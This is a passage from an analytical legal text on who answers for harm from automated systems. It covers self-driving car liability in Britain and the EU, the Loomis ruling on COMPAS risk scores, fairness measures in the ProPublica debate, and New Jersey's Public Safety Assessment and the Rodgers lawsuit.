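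The victim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if she has shown that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

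This would help the pedestrian in the example with the lurching taxi. She might show a street camera's recording of the car turning into her and ask for the software logs. Whether a safety driver was on board would not matter, because the claim concerns the product and not its operating mode. She would still have to sue, whereas a British victim of a listed car can go straight to an insurer. The directive covers only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules will still apply to many cars on the road.

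The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims show that someone's carelessness had led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. So if a taxi company supervises its cars carelessly and the software has no defect, each country's own law still governs the victim's claim.

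### The dispute over strict liability

One argument for strict liability is that the companies that build and run a self-driving taxi are better able to prevent harm and pay for it. They can test the software and buy insurance against its mistakes, while a pedestrian has no influence over it. Someone has to bear the cost of an accident even when nobody was to blame. Without strict liability, an injured person who can't prove fault bears that cost alone, although the company and its passengers benefit from the service.

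One objection to making insurers pay for every crash is the expense. Waymo's car was the main contributor in five to ten of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so an insurer that had to pay in all 64 would pay roughly six to thirteen times as often as one that paid only in those five to ten. The British Act avoids most of this expense because the insurer pays only if the car at least partly caused the accident. An insurer would not normally have to pay when another driver hits a self-driving taxi from behind at a red light.

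A company might be able to afford to pay for every crash if its cars are safe enough. At the crash rates Teoh and colleagues found, Waymo's cars would have 32 crashes over the distance in which human drivers have 100. If insurers pay out on half of the human crashes, they make 50 payments, while Waymo would make at most 32. This comparison assumes that the average payment is the same for both, and it would not hold for a company with a worse safety record.

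The condition about causation is also uncertain, because the 2018 Act doesn't explain when a car has "caused" an accident if it drove carefully and a child ran in front of it. In a case like the one in Santa Monica, an insurer could argue that the child's sudden movement was the only cause, and her family could reply that 17 mph was too fast outside a school. The court would then have to consider how well the car drove, which is much of what strict liability was supposed to avoid.

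Strict liability may also discourage companies from developing safer cars, especially small firms that could not survive a large claim. This objection applies more to the European directive, which makes the developer directly liable, than to the British scheme. Under section 5 of the British scheme, the insurer can bring only the claims that the victim could have brought, so the developer's legal exposure hardly changes. Fault-based law can also discourage investment, as the American carmakers' retreat from level 3 suggests.

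Proof is a more serious difficulty for the British approach, because the insurer has to prove what the victim no longer needs to. Having paid £160,000, it must show that the software was defective or the developer careless before it can recover anything. If the experts would cost £200,000, it has little reason to try, and everyone who buys insurance pays for the developer's mistake. An insurer with dozens of claims involving the same software could spread the cost of the experts across them, which a single victim could not do, but it would still need the data. The 2024 Act allows regulations that would make companies share data with insurers. Until they take effect, an insurer may have to go to court for the data and risk a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash data in the Key Largo case.

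## COMPAS and a sentencing judge in Wisconsin

British law makes an insurer pay the victim of a self-driving car before anyone has settled who was at fault. No one has a similar duty when an American court uses a risk score, because a judge still passes the sentence and the score is only one of the things he considers. In La Crosse, Wisconsin, Judge Scott Horne sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after telling him that a program called COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. Loomis could see his scores but not how the software had calculated them. His appeal led to the best-known American ruling on such scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

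### What COMPAS predicts

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed it in the 1990s to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. Staff answer 137 questions about a person, using criminal records and an interview. The questions cover family, friends, work and attitudes as well as crime, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Tool Profile*. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the person's parents have ever been in jail or prison, and how many of his friends take illegal drugs.

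COMPAS produces three risk scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, any new offence and a violent offence. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Each score ranks the person against a reference group, so an 8 means he is in the third-highest tenth of that group, not that he has an 80% chance of offending. A separate part of the report lists needs such as housing or drug treatment.

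Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret. Its guide for practitioners says the scores depend largely on criminal history and to a limited extent on things that can change, such as drug use. *Machine Bias*, by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that the company told ProPublica the formula included education and employment but did not share the calculations. A defendant can therefore check the answers on his form but cannot work out his score from them, the way a clerk could with Burgess's parole table.

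### The sentence

Prosecutors charged Loomis with five offences and said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The prosecutors dropped the other three, but under the plea agreement Horne could still consider them when he set the sentence.

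COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three scales. The presentence report containing the scores warned that they "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor still cited the scores as factors to consider in sentencing. Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his record under supervision. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

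### The objections and the ruling

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the scores had violated his right to due process because he could not check their accuracy, because they came from data about other people, and because the software took his sex into account.

On accuracy, the justices answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including twelve previous arrests, and he could have corrected any mistakes. But correcting the data would not fix an error in the formula. If the software gave far too much weight to arrests, a correct count of twelve would still produce a misleading score, and Loomis would have had no way to find out. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not even know whether the software compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Justice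 Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, and they had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

The justices accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. For example, according to the state's corrections department, a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has past failures under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. But the justices thought a score gave the judge more complete information about the person when read alongside other evidence. However, a judge who doesn't know the formula can count the same facts twice. Horne named Loomis's history and his risk assessment as separate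 reasons, although the scores came largely from that history.

The two sides could not agree on how the software used sex, because the formula was secret. The justices held that including sex made the scores more accurate, and data from Florida support them. In Broward County, which used the general version of COMPAS for everyone, 61.2% of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high risk, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Greater accuracy might not have defeated a claim that the state was treating men and women unequally, but Loomis did not bring one.

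The court upheld the sentence without dissent. Judges may consider a COMPAS score, but may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with COMPAS scores must state these limits and warn the judge that:

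- the developer has kept secret how the software weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the software compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has completed a validation study for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating
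- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### Checking whether the score decided the sentence

The permitted and forbidden uses of the score overlap. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone, but may use it to help assess whether the person can safely stay in the community. If the judge concludes that the person can't, the person will usually go to prison. A judge may also use a low score to spare someone a prison sentence they would otherwise receive, in which case the score affects who is imprisoned.

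Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by separating "considering" a score, which is allowed, from "relying" on it, which is not. But an appeal court can't observe which of the two a judge did. In Loomis's case, much of the evidence was Horne's statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. The justices accepted this and concluded that Horne had given the score "little or no weight".

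Horne may well have been right that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He believed that Loomis had been involved in a shooting, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS. But at the original hearing, Horne had named the risk assessment as one of his reasons. A judge defending a sentence also has a motive to remember it as well supported, and nobody can rerun the hearing without the score to check.

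A judge therefore need only list other factors to comply with the ruling, and nearly every criminal file contains some. Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the case. That would help show whether a judge understood the score, but not how much it had changed the sentence. Judges could check this effect more directly by writing down a provisional sentence before seeing the score and then explaining any change. Researchers can also compare decisions made with and without a score, as they have in experiments with a pretrial tool.

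The corrections department expects its own staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10% of cases, so an office that never disagreed would stand out. The court set no such figure for judges. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis based on Wisconsin data and interviews, found that a person's COMPAS level may not correspond to the length of their sentence and inferred that judges depart from the scores. This is weak evidence that the scores have no influence, because sentences depend heavily on the offence. A high score could add a year to many sentences without producing an obvious match between score and sentence.

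### Two measures of fairness

Two months before the ruling, ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS by race. It obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to public criminal records. To calculate error rates, it used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest.

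| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positives: medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negatives: low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

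Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the software was unbiased because a given rating meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, as the last row shows. ProPublica answered that the results look very different to people the software has wrongly classified as future criminals.

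Both sides' figures can be correct. In an invented example, two groups have 100 people each. In both groups, police later rearrest 60% of the people the software flags and 20% of those it does not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged, rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested | 40 | 60 |
| Base rate (everyone rearrested) | 40% | 30% |
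| False positive rate | 20 / 60 = 33% | 10 / 70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 10 / 40 = 25% | 15 / 30 = 50% |

A flagged person in either group has a 60% chance of rearrest, so the software passes Northpointe's test. It fails ProPublica's because people who would not be rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. The software rates more people in Group A as risky, so it flags more of them, including more by mistake. Group A also has fewer people who are not rearrested, so the mistaken flags affect a larger share of them.

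The relationship holds for any such table. Let p be the base rate, v the share of flagged people whom police rearrest, and m the false negative rate. Then:

False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Suppose two groups reoffend at different rates, but the people the software flags as high risk are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. The false positive and false negative rates then cannot both be the same across the groups, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues use this point in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* to defend risk assessment against charges of bias.

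The mathematics doesn't show which measure a court should prefer. A judge reading a score wants to know how likely the person is to be rearrested, and Northpointe's measure describes this. A law-abiding defendant cares more about his chance of being flagged by mistake. The county could narrow the gap in false positives by setting a higher threshold for black defendants, but officials would then be using race openly and, under the earlier threshold rule, treating needless detention as worse for one group than for the other. With a single threshold, law-abiding members of the group with the higher base rate are more likely to be flagged by mistake.

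The base rate itself is open to doubt because it counts arrests, not crimes. Holsinger and colleagues cite a figure that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. If some of that difference comes from where police look for drugs, two people with the same chance of rearrest may not be equally likely to commit a crime, and Northpointe's measure cannot detect this.

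ProPublica also made a mistake in building its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the sample contained too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this would lower the rearrest rates for people with medium or high scores, so a high score was a weaker sign of future rearrest than both sides' figures suggested. The correction has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

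ProPublica's finding concerns scores given before trial. ProPublica did not measure sentences and left out parole scores, but *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 journal article, describes the finding as showing that more white reoffenders received lighter sentences or parole.

### Untrained people and a two-variable formula

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, asked whether COMPAS predicted crime better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real Broward defendants, which gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and previous offences. The participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years and were told after every answer whether they were right.

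People asked to predict whether defendants would reoffend were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Pooling the answers of the 20 or so people who judged each defendant raised the figure to 67%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Court Software No Better Than Mechanical Turk at Predicting Repeat Crime*. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

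Holsinger and colleagues, several of whom have spent much of their careers developing or studying risk assessments, objected that the study's design helped the participants. The descriptions contained almost nothing but good predictors of crime, and the feedback taught participants which ones mattered. Participants also earned a $5 bonus for getting more than 65% right, so some might have looked up the best predictors. A judge has to read a thick file with a lot of irrelevant detail and seldom learns what a defendant did afterwards.

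Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants. Under conditions close to the original, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. In predicting new arrests for violent crime, which occurred in only 11% of cases, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Predicting that nobody would be arrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time.

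A score probably helps a judge more than the 2018 experiment suggests. Lin and colleagues gave people fuller descriptions of offenders whom another tool, the LSI-R, had assessed, and had them rank the offenders by risk. The half that people ranked as riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, little better than chance, while the riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%. The participants were not judges, but they had a lot of information and no feedback, two of the conditions that make a judge's task hard.

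The experiments do not undermine the result for the two-variable formula, which may matter more for Loomis's case. Abrahamson had already cited an earlier study in which sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS did. If a few facts from the public record predict rearrest about as well, courts could use a formula that any defendant can check and lose little accuracy. COMPAS's other questions may still help staff plan treatment, but Loomis objected only to the risk scores. Protecting Northpointe's business is a poor reason to keep a defendant from examining evidence against him when an open formula would serve the court about as well.

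### COMPAS in 2025 and 2026

Agencies still use COMPAS. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections, in its account of the 2025 fiscal year, describes using it from intake onwards to assess the risk of reoffending and plan programmes and supervision. A county jail in New Mexico uses it to predict misconduct in custody. The 2026 study *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* cites changes in the jail's population and in pretrial detention policy since the last check in 2020 as reasons to test the scores again.

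Equivant also sells a revised version, COMPAS-R, which has fewer questions and uses scoring the company calls "point-additive" and "transparent". If agencies adopt it and give defendants the list of points, a defendant could check his own total, which would answer much of Loomis's first objection. The Broward error rates come from people assessed with the older version in 2013 and 2014, so they may not hold for COMPAS-R.

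### Who could answer for a wrong score

A COMPAS score can be wrong because a clerk entered someone else's arrest. The defendant can spot that error on his form and ask for a correction before sentencing. If the formula gives arrests too much weight, only the developer is well placed to notice. A man rated 8 out of 10 who would never have reoffended may still have been scored accurately, since some people in any high-risk group do not reoffend.

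The judge answers for the sentence through his written reasons and on appeal. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their rulings, even mistaken ones. Appeal courts presume that a sentence is reasonable, and in Wisconsin a defendant must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. If Loomis had won, he would have received a new sentencing hearing, not compensation.

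Wisconsin's corrections department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, and four years later the state still had not completed a study of how well the tool worked on Wisconsin's own offenders. Officials could reasonably have to answer for that decision, whatever happened in any one case. But states have broad immunity from damages claims, and the department had warned people about misuse. Its presentation *COMPAS*, on the state's website, lists "In/Out Decision Tool" among the things that COMPAS is not.

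Northpointe, the developer, has no such immunity, but it markets its software as "Automated Decision Support", which leaves the decision to the buyer. A defendant who sued the company would first have to get past trade secrecy to show a fault in the formula. He would then have to prove that a better score would have led to a shorter sentence. A statement like Horne's, that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, would be strong evidence against him.

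## The Public Safety Assessment and release before trial

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) soon after an arrest, when a judge has to decide whether someone awaits trial at home or in jail, whereas Judge Horne read Loomis's COMPAS scores after a conviction. Judges have often set cash bail, a sum that the defendant must put up to go home. Poor defendants can spend months in jail because they can't pay even modest amounts. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a philanthropic organisation, developed the PSA to help courts base the decision on risk instead. New Jersey adopted it when the state almost entirely stopped using cash bail in January 2017, and its jail population fell by about 20% that year, according to WHYY's *Mother of slain N.J. man blames computer program for his shooting*.

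The PSA's formula is public, so a defendant can check his score, which Loomis could not do. Researchers have tested how the tool affects judges' decisions. In one trial, they withheld it from judges in half the cases.

### From nine facts to three scores

The PSA predicts three things about a defendant whom the court releases: whether he will miss a hearing, whether police will arrest him again, and whether they will arrest him for a violent offence. The first two predictions are scores from 1 to 6, and the third is a flag that is either on or off. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the nine facts behind them:

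- age at arrest
- whether the current charge is violent
- whether another charge was already pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier convictions for violence
- missed hearings in the past two years
- older missed hearings
- any earlier sentence to jail or prison

The Public Safety Assessment leaves out race, sex, work, housing, drug use and mental health. The developers set the weights with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact raises the odds of an outcome. They simplified the results into whole points to make scoring easy, according to a fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019).

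Suppose police arrest Daniel, a 22-year-old, for stealing a car. He is already awaiting trial on a drug charge, has one misdemeanour conviction, and missed one hearing last year. He has no record of violence and has never been sentenced to jail.

| Fact about Daniel | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
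| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed hearing in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| All other facts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

Separate tables convert the points into the final scores. For a new arrest, 7 or 8 points give a score of 5. The violence flag is triggered at 4 points. In Daniel's case, the drug charge adds the most points, though it has not been proved in court. Without it, he would have 4 points for a new arrest and a score of 3.

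Daniel's lawyer could do this sum on paper, but Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits court staff from scoring by hand, to avoid human error. It also requires every report to show the person's result on each of the nine factors and to keep the three scores separate. Daniel can therefore show how much any mistaken entry has added to his scores.

A public formula can still predict poorly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and cite a range of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, on a common measure of accuracy. The measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to fail than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5. Daniel's 5 is therefore evidence about him, but a tool at 0.64 still ranks more than a third of such pairs in the wrong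 order.

### From scores to a recommendation

The PSA produces two scores, each on a six-point scale, but doesn't itself recommend anything. Each state or county draws up a matrix that matches the scores to a level of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* suggests that a committee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others choose the level for every box in the grid. In the places where the developers tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time, but the committee has to make its first choices before the local figure is known, because that requires using the tool for a while.

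New Jersey's version has six possible results. They run from release on a promise to return, through three levels of monitoring, to level 3 with home detention or an electronic tag, and finally "No Release Recommended". New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) also contains a list of charges that raise the recommendation or fix it regardless of the scores. Small changes to Daniel's case show how these parts interact:

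| Daniel's case | Missed hearing | New arrest | New Jersey's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4 | 5 | Monitoring level 3 |
| He is 23 | 4 | 4 | Monitoring level 2 |
| The missed hearing was a clerk's error | 3 | 4 | Monitoring level 2 |
| He had no pending charge | 4 | 3 | Monitoring level 1 |
| The new charge is carrying a handgun without a permit | 4 | 5 | Level 3 with home detention or a tag |
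| The new charge is possessing an assault firearm | 4 | 5 | No release |

At level 3, staff phone Daniel every other week and see him in person every other week. At level 1, they only phone him once a month. The difference comes entirely from an unproven accusation. The last two rows have the same prediction as the first, but the recommendation changes because officials or legislators chose to change it. A June 2022 law requires court staff to recommend against release for certain gun charges (New Jersey Courts, 2022).

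The national guide leaves detention to the law rather than the matrix, which judges consult once they have decided to release someone. New Jersey's matrix does recommend jail for some people based on their scores, for example anyone who scores 6 on either scale and is charged with an offence that allows detention. Two places can therefore use the same PSA and give a man the same score of 6, but disagree about whether that score should affect whether he is jailed.

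The guide also casts doubt on much of what the matrix prescribes. Court date reminders can improve attendance by roughly 30 to 50%, but studies have generally failed to find that monitoring reduces arrests. Two studies of low-risk people found that monitoring had no effect or made things worse. Daniel has to attend fortnightly meetings because of his high score for a new arrest, but the meetings may do nothing to prevent an arrest, and a more accurate score would not make them more effective.

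### Kentucky's judges and the default

In Kentucky, a risk score began as advice to judges, then set the default decision, and later nearly determined the decision for minor charges. A 2011 law required judges to consider a score when setting bail. They were supposed to release defendants with low or moderate scores without demanding money, unless they had a reason not to. Kentucky used its own tool until it switched to the PSA in 2013.

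In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases from before and after the law. If judges had followed the default, about nine in ten defendants would have gone home without paying, but fewer than a third did so after the first bail decision. The law changed the kind of bail judges set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose by only a few percentage points, and that gain faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and new arrests also increased.

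A before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes, such as a change in whom the police arrested. But a sudden shift when the law took effect, followed by a gradual return, looks much more like judges reacting to a new rule and then losing interest in it. Contrary to the usual worry about automation bias, Kentucky's judges disregarded the recommendation most of the time.

Alex Albright, in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), found that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants with moderate scores. Before the law, black and white defendants were released without money bail at similar rates. Afterwards the rate was roughly 35% for white defendants and 25% for black defendants. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with larger white populations changed their practice more. Stevenson found no effect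 on racial gaps in detention once she allowed for regional trends. The two results are compatible because the terms of a first bail decision don't settle who ends up in jail. An audit of the formula alone would not have detected a disparity that came from judges' exceptions to it.

In a later study, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the score behind it because only some bail decisions came with an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation made judges substantially more lenient in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that if a released defendant commits a violent crime, the judge can point out that she followed the official advice. On this account, the recommendation reduces the blame a judge would face for a mistake, even if it gives her no new information about the defendant.

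Kentucky's courts then took judges out of some release decisions. Under a programme that became statewide in 2017, court staff release many people accused of nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanours without waiting for a judge if their scores are low enough. This is an automated decision in the sense used earlier, even though a member of staff carries it out, because the charge and the score are enough to trigger release. It also avoids the problem Stevenson found, that judges drift back to old habits. But nobody weighs facts outside the formula, such as a threat the defendant made to a neighbour. That may well be worth accepting for minor charges, because holding people until a judge is free also does harm.

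### The trial in Dane County

Kentucky's law reached every judge at once, so Dane County, Wisconsin, offered a cleaner test. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and colleagues ran a randomised trial there, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The trial randomised cases rather than judges. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received a printout only if the last digit was even. The printout showed the PSA scores, the matrix's recommendation, and the criminal history and age used to produce them. Defendants in the two groups had similar backgrounds. Assignment ran for 30 months, from 2017 to 2019.

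The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, the local name for release on a written promise. Someone who can pay cash bail still goes home, so the experiment measured how strict the judge's terms were, not directly who stayed in jail. Overall, the printout had little effect on the judge's choices or on what defendants did afterwards. The researchers found some signs that it led to milder terms for women and stricter ones for men with high scores.

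A tool could leave the overall rate of cash bail unchanged and still improve decisions if judges required bail from risky defendants instead of harmless ones. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), another paper from the trial, examines whether this happened. This is hard to check because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, so false positives, where bail was unnecessary, can't be observed.

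Randomisation gets around part of the obstacle. In each group of cases, let G be the share of defendants who receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble, and let N be the share who would have stayed out of trouble but get cash bail anyway. G can be counted and N can't. Together they make up everyone who would behave well on a signature bond, and because chance decided which cases got a printout, that total should be the same in both groups:

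G(with) + N(with) = G(without) + N(without)

Rearranging gives the change in needless bail:

N(with) − N(without) = G(without) − G(with)

In an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group, judges without the printout grant 700 signature bonds, and 560 of those defendants stay out of trouble. Judges with the printout grant 710, and 575 stay out of trouble. The printout group therefore has 15 more harmless people spared cash bail, although nobody can say which 15. Wrongful releases, which can be counted directly, also fall from 140 to 135. The calculation assumes that the printout affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

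In the real data, the PSA's recommendations did not improve the accuracy of judges' decisions to impose cash bail. Replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendation or with a large language model made the classifications worse. This second comparison is less exact. When the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge demanded cash, there is no record of what the defendant would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers could only calculate the range within which the answer must lie.

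One plausible reason for the result is that the printout repeated what the judge already knew. Criminal history and age are in the file, and a judge also sees information the nine factors leave out, such as the details of the alleged offence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether a judge decides better with it. Success on the first does not guarantee success on the others. They read the evidence as a whole as showing that such tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

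The design may hide some of the tool's influence, though, because the same court handled both odd and even cases. A judge who sees the scores in half her cases could learn roughly how the formula scores defendants and apply that to the other half, which would shrink the measured difference. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines this kind of problem. It reuses the Dane County data with simulated judges who vary in how readily they follow the tool, and measures how far the estimated effect moves from the original. The simulations can't show how the real judges behaved, but they are a reason not to treat the small effect as a fixed property of the PSA.

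*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a newer experiment in Utah that randomly assigned PSA recommendations to arrested people, who did not know which group they were in. The researchers also recorded everything the judge had at the time, including the sworn statements in which police explain an arrest, and used generative AI to account for the written material. Those statements make it easier to tell whether a judge who departs from the PSA is reacting to something real in the file. The researchers then used the data to look for ways to improve the PSA. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) had done the same with the Dane County trial, seeking new scoring rules that would very probably outperform the existing ones and be just as easy to read.

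### The killing of Christian Rodgers

On 5 April 2017, New Jersey State Police arrested Jules Black for carrying a pistol, which an earlier felony conviction barred him from having. A judge released him the next day on non-monetary conditions. On 9 April, someone shot and killed Christian Rodgers, a 26-year-old father of two, as he walked down a street. Rodgers's mother, June, said that Black and her son had recently quarrelled over a music video. Prosecutors charged Black with the murder, and he pleaded not guilty.

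June Rodgers sued the state's governor and attorney general, the Arnold Foundation, and Anne Milgram, a former vice-president of the foundation who had helped create the PSA. She wanted damages and an order to stop the use of the tool. Courthouse News (2017) reported that Duane Chapman, a television bounty hunter who campaigned against bail reform, was helping to pay for the case.

Her complaint said that the judge had released Black because of a low PSA score. Black's scores are not public. WHYY inferred a medium risk from the recommendation that he report to court staff every week, but his scores may have been higher. *AG letter asking for bail reform changes* (Honig, 2017) describes another New Jersey defendant at that time who had the same recommendation and a score of 5 out of 6 for a new arrest. If Black's scores were similar, the PSA had predicted a high risk of a new arrest, and the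 problem was what New Jersey had chosen to do about people with such scores.

Elie Honig, who headed the state's Division of Criminal Justice, sent that letter from the attorney general's office to the courts on 7 April, two days before the killing, while Black was free. He argued that the PSA and the state's matrix underestimated the danger in gun cases, and asked that anyone caught with a gun despite a legal ban automatically get a recommendation against release. One of the letter's examples was a man whom police had found with a loaded handgun, who scored 1 on both scales and went home on a promise to return. The PSA's nine facts don't distinguish a gun charge from any other non-violent charge, so a person with a clean record gets the lowest score whatever weapon he was carrying.

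The national guide from the foundation's partners acknowledges that even someone charged with the most serious violence will score very low if he has no criminal record, and it advises committees to write extra rules for such charges. In April 2017, New Jersey had extra rules for murder, robbery and several other offences, but not for the one Black was charged with.

### Why the court said the tool was not a product

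June Rodgers relied on the New Jersey Products Liability Act, which makes manufacturers and sellers strictly liable for defective products. A federal trial judge, Joseph Rodriguez, dismissed her case in June 2019, after the claims against the governor and the attorney general had already been dropped. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in March 2020 in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, a short opinion by Krause (2020). The ruling is non-precedential, so later courts don't have to follow it.

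The Act doesn't define "product", so both courts turned to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs. It defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, and includes other items, such as electricity, if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar. Krause concluded that the PSA fell outside this definition because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because it was a formula, neither tangible nor remotely like something tangible. The Restatement also excludes information, guidance and recommendations, partly because strict liability for spreading ideas would threaten free speech.

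Rodriguez had given a further reason in the US District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*. Even if the PSA were a product, June Rodgers had not plausibly shown that it led to her son's death, because a judge made the release decision. New Jersey judges must consider the score along with many other factors, and they can reject the recommendation. The appeal court left this point open because it did not need to decide it.

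Krause's first reason was that the foundation's distribution was non-commercial. June Rodgers did not dispute this on appeal, so the judges treated it as conceded. A company that sells risk scores for profit, as the developer of COMPAS does, could not rely on this reason.

The point about tangibility is harder to assess. Electricity is intangible too, so intangibility alone can't be enough to exclude something. It depends on how people use it. A recipe and a thermostat both work with information, but a cook can notice a mistake in a recipe and ignore it, while a thermostat turns on the heating at a set point without anyone thinking about it. The PSA was closer to the recipe in New Jersey, where a prosecutor and a judge can both look at a score and disagree with it, but it is closer to the thermostat in Kentucky's programme for minor charges. The free-speech argument is also much weaker in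 Kentucky's programme, because the score takes effect without having to persuade anyone.

So the ruling is reasonable for the use the court considered, but it is a poor guide to the same formula in a system that acts by itself. Legislators can also settle the matter, as the European Union did when it classed software as a product.

### Testing the argument about the judge

Rodriguez's argument about causation does not fit well with New Jersey's law. A judge there can keep a defendant in jail before trial only if the prosecutor asks for it, and no prosecutor did in Black's case. The judge was free to reject the recommendation but could not have kept Black in jail without that request.

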